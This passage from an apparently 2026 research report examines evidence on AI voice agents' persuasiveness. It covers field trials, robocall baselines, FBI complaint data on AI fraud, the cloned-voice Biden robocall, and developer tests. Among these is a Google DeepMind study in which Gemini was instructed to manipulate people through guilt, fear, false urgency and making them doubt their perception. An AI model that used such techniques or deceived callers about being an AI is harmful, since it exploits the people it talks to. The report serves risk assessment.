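The largest such trial, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a human.

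The study shows that a voice agent can hold long, structured conversations with tens of thousands of real people. It is not evidence of persuasion, because an interviewer collects information and doesn't try to change anyone's mind. Jabarian and Henkel report in the August 2025 version that the agent said at the start that it was an AI. Only 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% of interviews had technical problems. When applicants were given the choice, 78% picked the AI. But applicants want the job, so they have a strong reason to stay on the line.

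In September 2024, a voice agent phoned 1,878 patients in Pennsylvania and Maryland who were due for bowel-cancer screening and offered to send them a test kit. Bhimani, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities*, report that 18.2% of Spanish-speaking and 7.1% of English-speaking patients accepted. Overall, about 10% of everyone on the list accepted, or 18% of those the agent reached. The calls averaged six minutes in Spanish and four in English, compared with 28 seconds for the debt collector.

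These patients had no online account with the health system, which had little chance of reaching them by email. But the study did not compare the agent with a human caller or a letter, so it is unclear how many patients would have accepted a kit offered in those ways. Agreeing to receive a kit is also easier than using it. Most of the study's authors work for Hippocratic AI, which makes the agent.

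Selling is closer to manipulation, but the evidence on it comes from staged calls. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues, 2025) tested a voice version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that was given a sales playbook extracted from recordings of a company's best human sellers. The AI and human sellers phoned actors who played cooperative, sceptical and annoyed customers. Seven experienced evaluators scored recordings of these calls without being told which sellers were AI.

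The AI matched the humans at introducing itself and explaining the product, but scored lower on handling objections and pushing for a sale, partly because its instructions stressed politeness and it gave way too easily. The developers rewrote the instructions and trained the model on some examples, which raised its scores for objections and sales drive by roughly 20%. It was then only slightly behind the humans in the hardest scenario. Because these changes helped so much, the earlier low scores are weak evidence of what the technology can do. However, all the scores are opinions about recordings, and the test involved no real purchases.

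Language models were similarly lenient in simulated debt negotiations, where they conceded more than human collectors did. This finding comes from *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025), as summarized in *EmoDebt* (2025).

Companies are nevertheless building debt collectors on these models. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, describe a Thai voice agent that must confirm it is speaking to the debtor before mentioning the debt, and may say only sentences from an approved list. They tested whether it followed the procedure, not whether people paid. An agent restricted this way can't compose a new argument for each reply, which is the main strength of a language model. Lenders who obey the law may therefore never find out how persuasive an unrestricted agent would be, but fraudsters can still use one.

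A trial in Germany may provide better evidence on how people react to being called by AI. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) is a registered plan to have a language-model agent phone 8,000 customers of a technology company to arrange appointments. For half of them, the agent adds a sentence explaining why an AI is calling, such as being able to offer an earlier appointment. The calls were due to end in December 2025, but the registry lists no results.

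### Recorded political calls as a baseline

Campaigns have made automated calls with recorded messages for decades. These calls are a baseline for conversational ones because they cost just as little and it is just as hard to get people to listen.

Most trials of recorded calls have found little or no effect on turnout. One of the largest involved 463,529 voters before a 2006 Republican primary in Texas. The popular governor, Rick Perry, recorded a message supporting a judge, and each call cost about five cents. According to J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?*, the message reached 85% of the voters it targeted, mostly through answering machines, but had no significant effect on whether people voted or for whom.

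*Large-Scale Evidence for the Effectiveness of Partisan GOTV Robo Calls* (Kling and Stratmann, 2022) found that recorded calls in the 2014 American midterm elections produced three additional votes per thousand people called. Such calls are cheap to repeat, and three extra calls raised the effect to seven votes per thousand. With six calls, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, perhaps because people got annoyed.

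Three per thousand is much smaller than the effects in the text experiments, but Kling and Stratmann counted everyone on the list, including people who never picked up. In Texas, 31% answered in person. If the same share answered in 2014 and the whole effect came from them, the calls got about 1 in 100 of the people who answered to vote.

A voice agent would not need to be much more effective than a recorded call to compete on cost. If it called 1,000 people, 310 answered, and each talked for three minutes, the conversations would cost about $74 at $0.08 a minute, before telephone charges. At the Texas price, 1,000 recorded calls cost $50. The agent would have to produce four or five votes per thousand people called to match the recording's cost per vote. The three-minute assumption is doubtful, since voters have no reason to talk to a machine for that long.

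An experiment with typed conversations shows how hard it is to recruit voters. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in three American states and offered to pay them to use an AI platform. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than 1 in 1,000. Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed participants' political views very little.

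### Why AI lost at debt collection and won at fundraising

The Chinese AI debt collector did clearly worse than humans, but in the text experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, Claude increased donations about three times as much as professional canvassers. The two studies differ in model, medium, task and audience, and the other trials help narrow down which of these differences matter.

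| Request | AI system | Did people know it was AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay a late instalment (China) | Scripted caller, 2021–22 | The voice made it obvious | 12 points less than humans by day 5 |
| Repay a loan (loan-collection firm) | Agent with set emotions | No disclosure | 49–94% more than humans with suitable emotions |
| Renew a loan | Scripted caller, 2019 or earlier | No disclosure | Equal to skilled humans |
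| Renew a loan | Scripted caller, 2019 or earlier | Disclosure at the start | About 80% fewer sales than without disclosure |
| Give away part of a £1 bonus | Claude Opus 4.6, typed | No disclosure | 3.2 times the humans' effect |

Older technology can't be the whole explanation, because the loan-renewal caller was even older and matched skilled humans. But its task was easier, because the customer only had to accept or decline an attractive offer, usually within a minute, which a script can cover. Debtors have excuses, disputes and money troubles, which a system with seven categories of reply handles badly. A current model should do much better at debt collection. The lender's own upgrades are a poor guide to how much better, because they mainly improved speech recognition. The best one added 3 points by day 5.

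Debt collection doesn't inherently favour humans either, since Fang, Chang and colleagues' agents beat them at it. Unlike with the successful agents, borrowers could tell that the Chinese lender's caller was an AI. This is probably a large part of why it failed, and a randomised comparison in which loan renewals fell after disclosure supports that explanation. But recognition can't be decisive everywhere, because many people in the simulated scam calls complied with a caller they took for a machine, and the disclosed shopping assistant sold as much as human staff. People seem to object to a caller being a machine mainly when they would rather not do what it asks.

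The short length of the calls mattered more than the use of voice. Two people speaking at a normal pace exchange about 70 words in 28 seconds. The AI debt collector had too little time to deliver the amount of information that gave AI its lead in text, and its model could not have produced that much.

The audiences also differed greatly. Claude's donors had agreed to a conversation and were deciding what to do with a pound they had just received. The borrowers had fallen behind at least twice, and many probably had little money to spare. This difference probably explains much of the AI's fundraising success in absolute terms, but less of its lead over the canvassers, who typed to the same kind of participants.

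A voice agent with a current model and a natural voice would avoid the fixed script and recognisably artificial voice, the two handicaps that best explain the Chinese result. It would still be calling reluctant people who can hang up. We don't yet know whether it would outperform human collectors. A lender could test this by randomly dividing one list of borrowers among human callers, voice agents that disclose they are AI and voice agents that don't.

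More humanlike AI voices may not help for long. Choi and colleagues point out that once people can no longer tell AI voices from human ones, they may assume that every caller is a machine and cooperate less with all callers. In the survey of scam calls, listeners already mistook most of the human voices for AI.

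## Recorded cases and complaint figures

Police complaints, court records and news reports show how people have used AI voices outside experiments. Nobody collected them to measure persuasion, and they rarely establish both whether a voice was synthetic and whether it changed what anyone did.

### The FBI's figures for 2025

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online fraud and other cybercrime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of about $893 million. These complaints made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for about $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses.

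A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI, so the label depends mainly on what victims wrote, and they may have been guessing. The label covers AI-written messages, fake profiles and faked videos as well as voices. It can also include a complaint from someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading" program without dealing with an AI system.

The FBI does not publish the number of AI-related complaints that involved a phone call. The closest figure is for distress scams, in which criminals use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams, about 0.6% of all AI-related losses. The table shows investment fraud and five other types of crime that often involve calls.

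| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and distress scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
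| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

In business email compromise, a criminal tricks a company into sending money, and the FBI notes that a cloned voice can support the request. Even if every AI-related complaint in the last five rows had involved a call, those calls would account for only $86 million, just under 10% of AI-related losses. The true share could be higher, because investment fraudsters also use cloned voices. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime also leaves out almost 8,900 of the AI-related complaints and about $95 million of the losses.

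People whose complaints mentioned AI lost $40,000 on average, compared with $20,700 across all complaints. Most of the difference comes from investment fraud, which costs victims far more than most other crimes and made up 19% of the AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Without it, the averages are about $14,500 and $13,100, so the overall figures don't show that AI makes fraud twice as damaging.

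People aged 60 and over reported 39% of the AI-related losses and 37% of losses overall, so the figures do not suggest that AI fraud is especially a problem for older people.

### Too high or too low?

The FBI said the AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Many victims never report the crime, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). Others report it without realising that AI was involved, and a victim who believed a cloned voice may never learn that it was fake.

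The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million in AI-related investment fraud losses and the $8.6 billion total for investment fraud shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap would be just as large if most investment fraud didn't use AI.

Some victims will also have wrongly blamed AI. In the survey of scam calls by Heiding and colleagues, listeners mistook most of the human voices for AI. A grandmother who learns that the caller wasn't her grandson may well conclude that someone cloned his voice, although criminals were running this scam with human impersonators long before cloning was cheap.

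The losses AI caused could therefore be higher or lower than $893 million, but the complaints show that thousands of people a year now believe AI played a part in a crime against them.

### The fake Biden call in New Hampshire

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a calling company placed 9,581 calls with a recorded message in a voice like President Joe Biden's. The message urged likely Democratic voters to "save your vote for the November election", as if voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November. The caller ID showed the number of a former state party chair who was helping to run a campaign for Biden.

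The evidence that the voice was synthetic is unusually good. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes how the message was made. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and had an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, produce the recording for $150 with software from ElevenLabs. Both men admitted their part, their emails confirm it, and the security company Pindrop identified the same software from the audio. The call was a recorded robocall with a cloned voice, not a voice agent that could respond to people.

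There is no comparable evidence that the call kept anyone from voting. Three voters who sued Kramer had realised that the caller wasn't Biden, and all three voted, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). They are unlikely to be typical, since people who see through a fake call are probably more likely to sue over it. At least one other person seems to have believed the message. When the former party chair returned a missed call that evening, a woman said she had heard from President Biden and asked to be taken off the calling list. It is not known whether she voted.

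Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer denied the call had reduced turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. Biden could have won easily even if the call had slightly reduced turnout. In the 2014 midterms, recorded calls reminding people to vote brought out about three extra voters per thousand people called. If the fake Biden call had kept people at home at the same rate, about 29 fewer people would have voted, far too few to notice in the result. A false message from a president might have a larger effect than an ordinary reminder, but nobody compared the turnout of people who got the call with that of similar people who didn't.

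In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, not for the cloned voice. It counted $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The FCC had to show that Kramer meant to deceive voters, but not that any voter acted on the message. Within three weeks of the calls, it had confirmed that existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls cover AI voices. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

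A state jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025) reports that the defence called the primary a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. The defence also argued that Biden was not a declared candidate and that the message never gave his name. Kramer admitted arranging the call and testified that he meant it as a warning about AI.

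In the voters' lawsuit, a federal judge ordered Kramer in November 2025 to pay each of the three voters $7,500 and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. This was a default judgment, meaning the court accepted the voters' factual claims because Kramer hadn't responded. Kramer said he would not pay, and he has also refused to pay the FCC's fine, according to Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

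Kramer never disputed that the voice was synthetic, so his acquittal is no reason to doubt it. The judgment against him is not evidence that the voice persuaded anyone.

### A fake minister and a real payment

In February 2025, callers posing as Italian Defence Minister Guido Crosetto and his staff phoned some of Italy's best-known businesspeople. They asked for money to free kidnapped journalists and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million. The BBC reported that month that police had traced the money to an account in the Netherlands and frozen it.

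This time someone clearly was persuaded, but the evidence about the voice is weaker. News reports described it as an AI clone, but a victim can't tell from memory whether a familiar voice was a clone or a good human mimic. Proving which it was would take a recording or the criminals' own files. Even if the voice was cloned, a person rather than an AI system could have held the conversation, using software that changes their voice as they talk.

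It is also unclear how much the voice contributed. The callers had a story about hostages, a reason for secrecy, apparent staff to make the introductions and a promise of repayment. The survey of scam calls suggests that a believable story can work even when listeners suspect the voice.

People also impersonate officials outside Italy. The FBI warned in May and December 2025 about messages from people posing as senior US officials.

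### "Ashley", a caller that admitted to being AI

In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, used a voice agent named Ashley to phone likely primary voters. *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI-powered political campaign caller* (Tong and Coster, 2023) reports that Ashley called thousands of people in its first weekend. Unlike the fake Biden, Ashley held conversations. It used voters' profiles to choose which issues to raise, and its makers said it spoke more than 20 languages.

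Ashley told people that it was an AI, so no one had to establish whether the voice was synthetic. Its developer, Civox, also deliberately gave it a robotic voice, although no law required either step. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world* (2023) adds that Ashley told people it was recording the call and offered to have a human contact them if it couldn't answer a question. Campaign staff could read the transcripts afterwards. Civox would not disclose the price but said Ashley cost less than paid human callers and more than recorded calls.

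Neither Civox nor the campaign published any measure of Ashley's effect. Tong and Coster quote one voter, aged 63, who knew at once that the caller wasn't human but said it had kept his attention and he liked its honesty. His reaction shows that disclosure doesn't make everyone hang up, but not how many people did or whether those who stayed became more likely to vote for Daniels.

Ashley also got a lot of press coverage, which a little-known candidate may value as much as the calls. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) lists Ashley among several campaign "firsts" that attracted attention, and notes that candidates sometimes used them as publicity stunts.

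### The 2026 midterms

Civox expected its agents to make tens of thousands of calls a day by the end of 2023 and more than 100,000 soon after. Reports from the 2026 midterm campaigns don't suggest that AI political calling became routine that quickly. In April 2026, a Republican operative said AI agents that phone voters to persuade them were still to come, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026).

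Campaigns have used AI for text messages instead. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (October 2026) describes campaigns experimenting with them to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. The most detailed figures come from Vector Political, a company that sells AI texting. In OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), Marty Santalucia, a partner there, says the company had sent 2.5 million messages that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

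That is about one conversation for every hundred messages. Santalucia also says that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which works out to a similar 0.5–2% of the people contacted. These are a seller's own figures, and they count engagement rather than changed votes. Still, they give some idea of how many people will talk to a political AI system without being paid. According to Santalucia, some talk to the company's agent for hours. The people who talk longest are unlikely to be typical voters, and they may be the ones who already care most about politics.

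A large number of calls doesn't show that AI made them either. Higher Ground Labs (2026), which invests in campaign technology, describes a congressional campaign in California that placed 1.5 million calls at about a quarter of the usual cost per call. Two engineers had built the campaign's own software for canvassing, phone banking and data analysis. Higher Ground Labs presents this as a success for AI-assisted campaigning, but doesn't say that an AI spoke to voters. The software may just have lowered the cost of calls made by volunteers.

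There is so far no reliable public record of AI phone calls persuading voters on a large scale in these elections. Some AI calls may have gone unnoticed, particularly if the callers didn't disclose that they were AI.

### Why records can't show how much AI adds

These cases show that people misuse AI voices, that a convincing recording can cost as little as $150 and that a caller posing as a public figure can obtain a very large payment. Measuring how much harm AI adds would require knowing what would have happened without it.

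Suppose criminals phone 1,000 grandparents with a cloned voice and 50 of them pay. If an ordinary tearful voice would have persuaded 40, cloning added 10 victims. A complaint system that recorded and labelled every case correctly would still count 50 AI frauds. To estimate the extra 10, researchers would need a comparable group who got the same call in an ordinary voice. They would also need to know how many people hung up, and those people rarely file complaints.

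AI can also increase harm without making any single call more persuasive. If voice agents let the same criminals phone 10,000 grandparents instead of 1,000, and the success rate stays at 4%, the number of victims rises from 40 to 400. Complaint records don't include the number of calls placed, so we can't use them to distinguish this effect from an increase in persuasiveness. They also don't show when a gang has replaced its human callers with software but defrauded the same number of people.

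Comparing yearly figures won't soon show whether criminals are using AI more. Total losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, but the FBI had no 2024 count of AI-related complaints to compare with the new one. If the next count is higher, criminals may be using AI more, or victims may have become quicker to suspect it.

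## Tests by AI developers before release

A controlled test can separate the effect of an AI voice from everything else about a call, which complaint files and court records can't do. AI developers are in a good position to run such tests because they have each model before the public does and can still change it or hold it back. OpenAI measured the persuasiveness of a voice model in 2024, but the safety report for its current voice model contains no such measurement. Google has run larger experiments on manipulation, but only in text.

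### OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's voice

OpenAI's 2024 test seems to be the first that a developer published on whether a voice model persuades people. More than 3,800 Americans took part. Some heard a clip recorded by GPT-4o or a human, and others talked with GPT-4o or another person. OpenAI measured how far participants' hypothetical party preferences shifted. It surveyed only people in states where three election forecasters all considered the Senate race safe, presumably to avoid influencing a close election.

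The AI clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations. These ratios don't measure how much anyone's preferences shifted. The ratio for conversations would be 65% whether humans shifted preferences by 4 points and GPT-4o by 2.6, or humans by 1 point and GPT-4o by 0.65.

A week later, OpenAI surveyed participants again and measured effects close to zero, at 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips. It then played them clips that supported the opposing side, to undo any lasting influence.

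OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice a "low" risk and its text just inside "medium", using thresholds it had set in advance. The model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons.

The two ratings don't show that GPT-4o was less persuasive when it spoke. The text test measured opinions on particular political topics, which are probably easier to change than the party preferences in the voice test. The human opponents also differed between the two tests.

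The result is now mainly of historical interest, because later models are clearly more persuasive, at least in text. The test also didn't settle whether false information is more persuasive in a voice instructed to sound emotional, as OpenAI's red teamers (people who look for dangerous behaviour before release) had feared.

### What happened to persuasion in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI ran the test under its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. At the time, the framework covered four risks: persuasion, hacking, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. A "high" rating for any of them would have delayed the release until safeguards lowered the rating to "medium". OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion by April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

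That month OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The new version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk must also be plausible, measurable and new, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria and often needed society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

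Phone fraud would be unlikely to meet OpenAI's threshold. All the online crime reported to the FBI in 2025 cost victims $20.9 billion, about a tenth of $200 billion. But the threshold is so high that harm well below it can still be worth measuring. A voice model could double the losses from phone fraud and still remain far below the threshold.

The blogger thezvi criticized the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objecting that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", OpenAI's label for risks that need more study before it can track them fully. One research category does mention successful social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), but only as a step in a longer operation that a model carries out by itself.

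Fortune (2025) also reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. The *Science* experiments showed that further training can greatly affect how persuasive a model is.

OpenAI has since addressed manipulation again in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion, with no mention of fraud against individuals. OpenAI has defined three levels of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after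 release may work better than testing models beforehand.

OpenAI's argument has some merit, because the damage from a calling campaign depends partly on how many people it reaches, which no laboratory test can measure. Monitoring can also reveal how criminals use a model. But it detects misuse only after people have received the calls, and it doesn't show whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one.

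### OpenAI's later voice models

OpenAI made its voice models easier to use on the phone after dropping persuasion from the framework. In August 2025 it launched gpt-realtime with a way to connect it to phone calls, according to TechTarget. In May 2026 it added GPT-Realtime-2, its first voice model with reasoning comparable to GPT-5's (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches three new voice models for developers*).

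GPT-Live followed in July. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes new speech tests that check whether the model responds safely to difficult requests. Some of the tests used recordings from people who had agreed to share them. On those recordings, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 out of 1 for requests about illegal or harmful activities, up from 0.74 for the previous voice model. A high score means the model usually avoids helping users do harm, which could include running a scam. The score doesn't measure how persuasive the model would be if someone got around its safety limits or an operator gave it instructions that looked harmless.

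The same tests covered emotional reliance, the closest they came to testing the influence of an AI companion. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on real recordings and its predecessor scored 0.88, a difference that could be due to chance. On artificial prompts, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91, an improvement on its predecessor's 0.72. OpenAI warns that the artificial prompts test clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous. The score on real recordings is therefore probably the better guide to how the model treats a lonely user.

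Red teamers also tested "scams and manipulation", but the card gives no separate result for these tests. OpenAI reports no experiment that measured whether people who talked to GPT-Live changed their minds or did what it asked. OpenAI's safety advisers assessed the model for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, the three risks that the framework still tracks.

OpenAI's priorities look similar for its main text model. The safety overview in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses hacking, resistance to misuse, and whether the model stays within its instructions. It also reports that the model handles requests to commit fraud more safely, but it doesn't mention a test of persuasion.

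### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

The most thorough developer test of AI manipulation is a study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, published in March 2026. It consists of nine experiments with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health. The model was Gemini 3 Pro, and all the conversations were typed.

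The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of roughly equal size. The first group talked to a version of Gemini with a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. The second talked to a version with the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and with instructions not to deceive people or invent information. The third group, the control, read one-sided information cards. The conversations lasted at least five turns.

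The tasks gave people something to decide and a little money to lose:

- **Public policy.** Gemini argued for or against a policy. People could then sign a petition and donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group.
- **Finance.** People divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, while Gemini argued for one of them. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a real $1 bonus in their chosen mix. They believed that the investment could double, stay the same or lose half its value.
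- **Health.** People chose between two food supplements, one more effective and the other with less risk of side effects. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The amounts were similar in Britain and India. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and participants had to stay in the browser window so they couldn't look up the groups.

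The researchers recorded whether people who were neutral or leaned towards Gemini's position became more convinced, and whether people who leaned the other way switched sides. The table compares the two versions of Gemini with the information cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became more convinced | Both did better | Both did better, the manipulative version most of all | The version without instructions to manipulate did worse |
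| Switched sides | Both did better | Both did better | Only the manipulative version did better |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | Both did better | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gave up or risked money | No clear difference | Both did better | No clear difference |

Gemini was most effective in finance, where it got more people to stake money. Its weaker results in health may partly reflect the control group's cards, which were written as reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it had.

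People in India also responded differently from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, the Indian participants were less likely to become more convinced but more likely to take an action or commit money. A developer that tested only Americans, or measured only opinions, could therefore misjudge the risk in other countries.

### More manipulation without more effect

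To measure propensity, the researchers had another AI model look for eight manipulative techniques in Gemini's replies, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. They checked the AI model's judgments against 5,401 human ratings. These checks covered only conversations about public policy, so the researchers counted techniques only in the policy experiments.

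When instructed to manipulate, Gemini used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% without such instructions. The 8.8% is a share of replies, so the share of conversations affected is higher. If the techniques occurred at random across replies, about 37% of conversations with five replies would contain at least one. The true share is probably smaller, because the techniques are likely to be concentrated in some conversations.

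The first version used manipulative techniques more than three times as often as the second, but the two didn't differ detectably in how many people they persuaded about public policy. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses such techniques does not consistently predict how effectively it manipulates people. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less persuasion, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people distrust their surroundings were associated with more.

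These associations don't show what effect each technique had. Gemini may have used fear or guilt when someone was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both why it used the technique and why the technique failed. The researchers also tested many associations without correcting for the number of tests, so some could be due to chance.

The comparison between the two versions is stronger evidence because people were randomly assigned to them. Manipulation may have replaced something that works just as well. In the *Science* experiments, facts and evidence were the most effective approach, and a reply that uses guilt has less room for them. But each version had only about 1,100 participants per topic on average, so a difference of 5 points could go undetected. The measure of switching sides had even fewer participants, because it included only people who initially disagreed.

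The result also doesn't show that manipulation is useless. The manipulative version did better on one measure in finance and one in health, the two subjects in which nobody counted the techniques. And in phone fraud, lying can succeed where honest arguments can't, because few people would give their bank code to a caller who admitted to being a stranger.

The finding means that developers cannot substitute one measure for the other. Training a model to use fewer manipulative techniques reduces the process harm but may leave the model just as able to talk someone into a bad investment.

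### Google's threshold for manipulation

Google uses this research to decide whether its models are safe to release. It added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and kept it in the April 2026 version (Google, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). A model reaches the threshold for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI.

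Google calls the threshold exploratory and gives no number for "substantially". It also sets lower alert thresholds to give warning before a model reaches the full one. For weapons of mass destruction, the April version added a separate level for harm that is significant but not severe. Manipulation has no such level, although fraud against individuals might fit one.

A model that reached the threshold would need safeguards against misuse and protection against theft of the model itself. Google recommends only moderate protection against theft, partly because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. That reasoning fits political influence better than phone fraud, because a victim of phone fraud can lose money before the call ends.

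Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results against this threshold. In an experiment with 610 people in Britain, Gemini 3 Pro on most measures changed beliefs and behaviour more than information cards did. It used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not detectably more effective. Google concluded that the model was not near the alert thresholds.

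The experiment found no detectable difference between the models, but this is weak reassurance. Even if each model had been tested on as many people as the whole persuasion group (421), the test would reliably detect only differences of at least about 10 percentage points on a measure where around half of people change. Several small increases from one model to the next could go unnoticed, although comparing each new model with the same information cards might eventually reveal them. The results also describe an older model, since Google has moved on to Gemini 4 and its voice version.

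The larger study came out four months after this report, and Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its model testing on such experiments. Akbulut and colleagues list audio as a subject for future research. For now, Google's published threshold covers how a model can change people's beliefs and behaviour, but the evidence behind it comes from people who read the model's text.

### Simulated users and comparisons between developers

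Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers also use simulated users. A second chatbot plays the person, and the model under test tries to influence that simulated user. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro this way. The simulated user had a decision to make, and Gemini either helped it decide or tried to persuade it, with a list of manipulative techniques available. Another program then counted the techniques.

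This method is useful for measuring propensity because a developer can run thousands of conversations overnight, including some that would be too distressing for a human participant. Other tests of propensity don't need a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues mention DarkBench, which tests models for habits such as flattery and trying to keep people chatting.

A simulated user can't show that a human would be persuaded. When it writes "you've convinced me", it is producing a likely continuation of the conversation, shaped by its training and instructions. It has no savings to lose and no relatives who might be in trouble. It will probably comply more often if researchers instruct it to be trusting than if they instruct it to be suspicious. The compliance rate then depends on the researchers' guess about how people respond, which is what the test should measure.

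Simulation can also distort the persuader's behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with simulated users than with real people, probably because the simulated users conversed differently. The problem would be worse for phone calls, because a text-based simulated user doesn't hear a worried tone, feel awkward about a silence or get tired and hang up.

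Researchers could make simulations more useful by checking them against experiments on people. If simulated users ranked ten scripts in the same order as people did, a developer could use the simulation to choose which new scripts to test on people. But a new voice model might persuade in ways the earlier experiments didn't cover, so the developer would still need to test it on people.

Tests of propensity are also the easiest way to compare developers. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how often models agree to try to persuade someone of a harmful or false position, but not whether the attempts would work. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases on clearly harmful topics. A later round found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, while Gemini 3 Pro had got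 worse. All three models now have successors.

Other developers have also written about the subject. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anthropic on how persuasive its models are and a model card from Meta. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among the seven risks it assesses. Of the developers' experiments described here, only OpenAI's 2024 test measured the effect on people who heard the model speak.

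### What a full test of a voice system needs

A full test would use live calls rather than recordings. It would also need several comparisons, each of which answers a different question.

| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A persuasive voice agent and one that discusses an unrelated topic | Whether the agent persuades |
| A voice agent told to manipulate and one told to persuade honestly | Whether manipulation makes it more effective |
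| Spoken and typed versions of the same agent, each with its own control group | Whether a voice adds anything |
| A voice agent and skilled human callers | Whether AI is more dangerous than the callers people already face |

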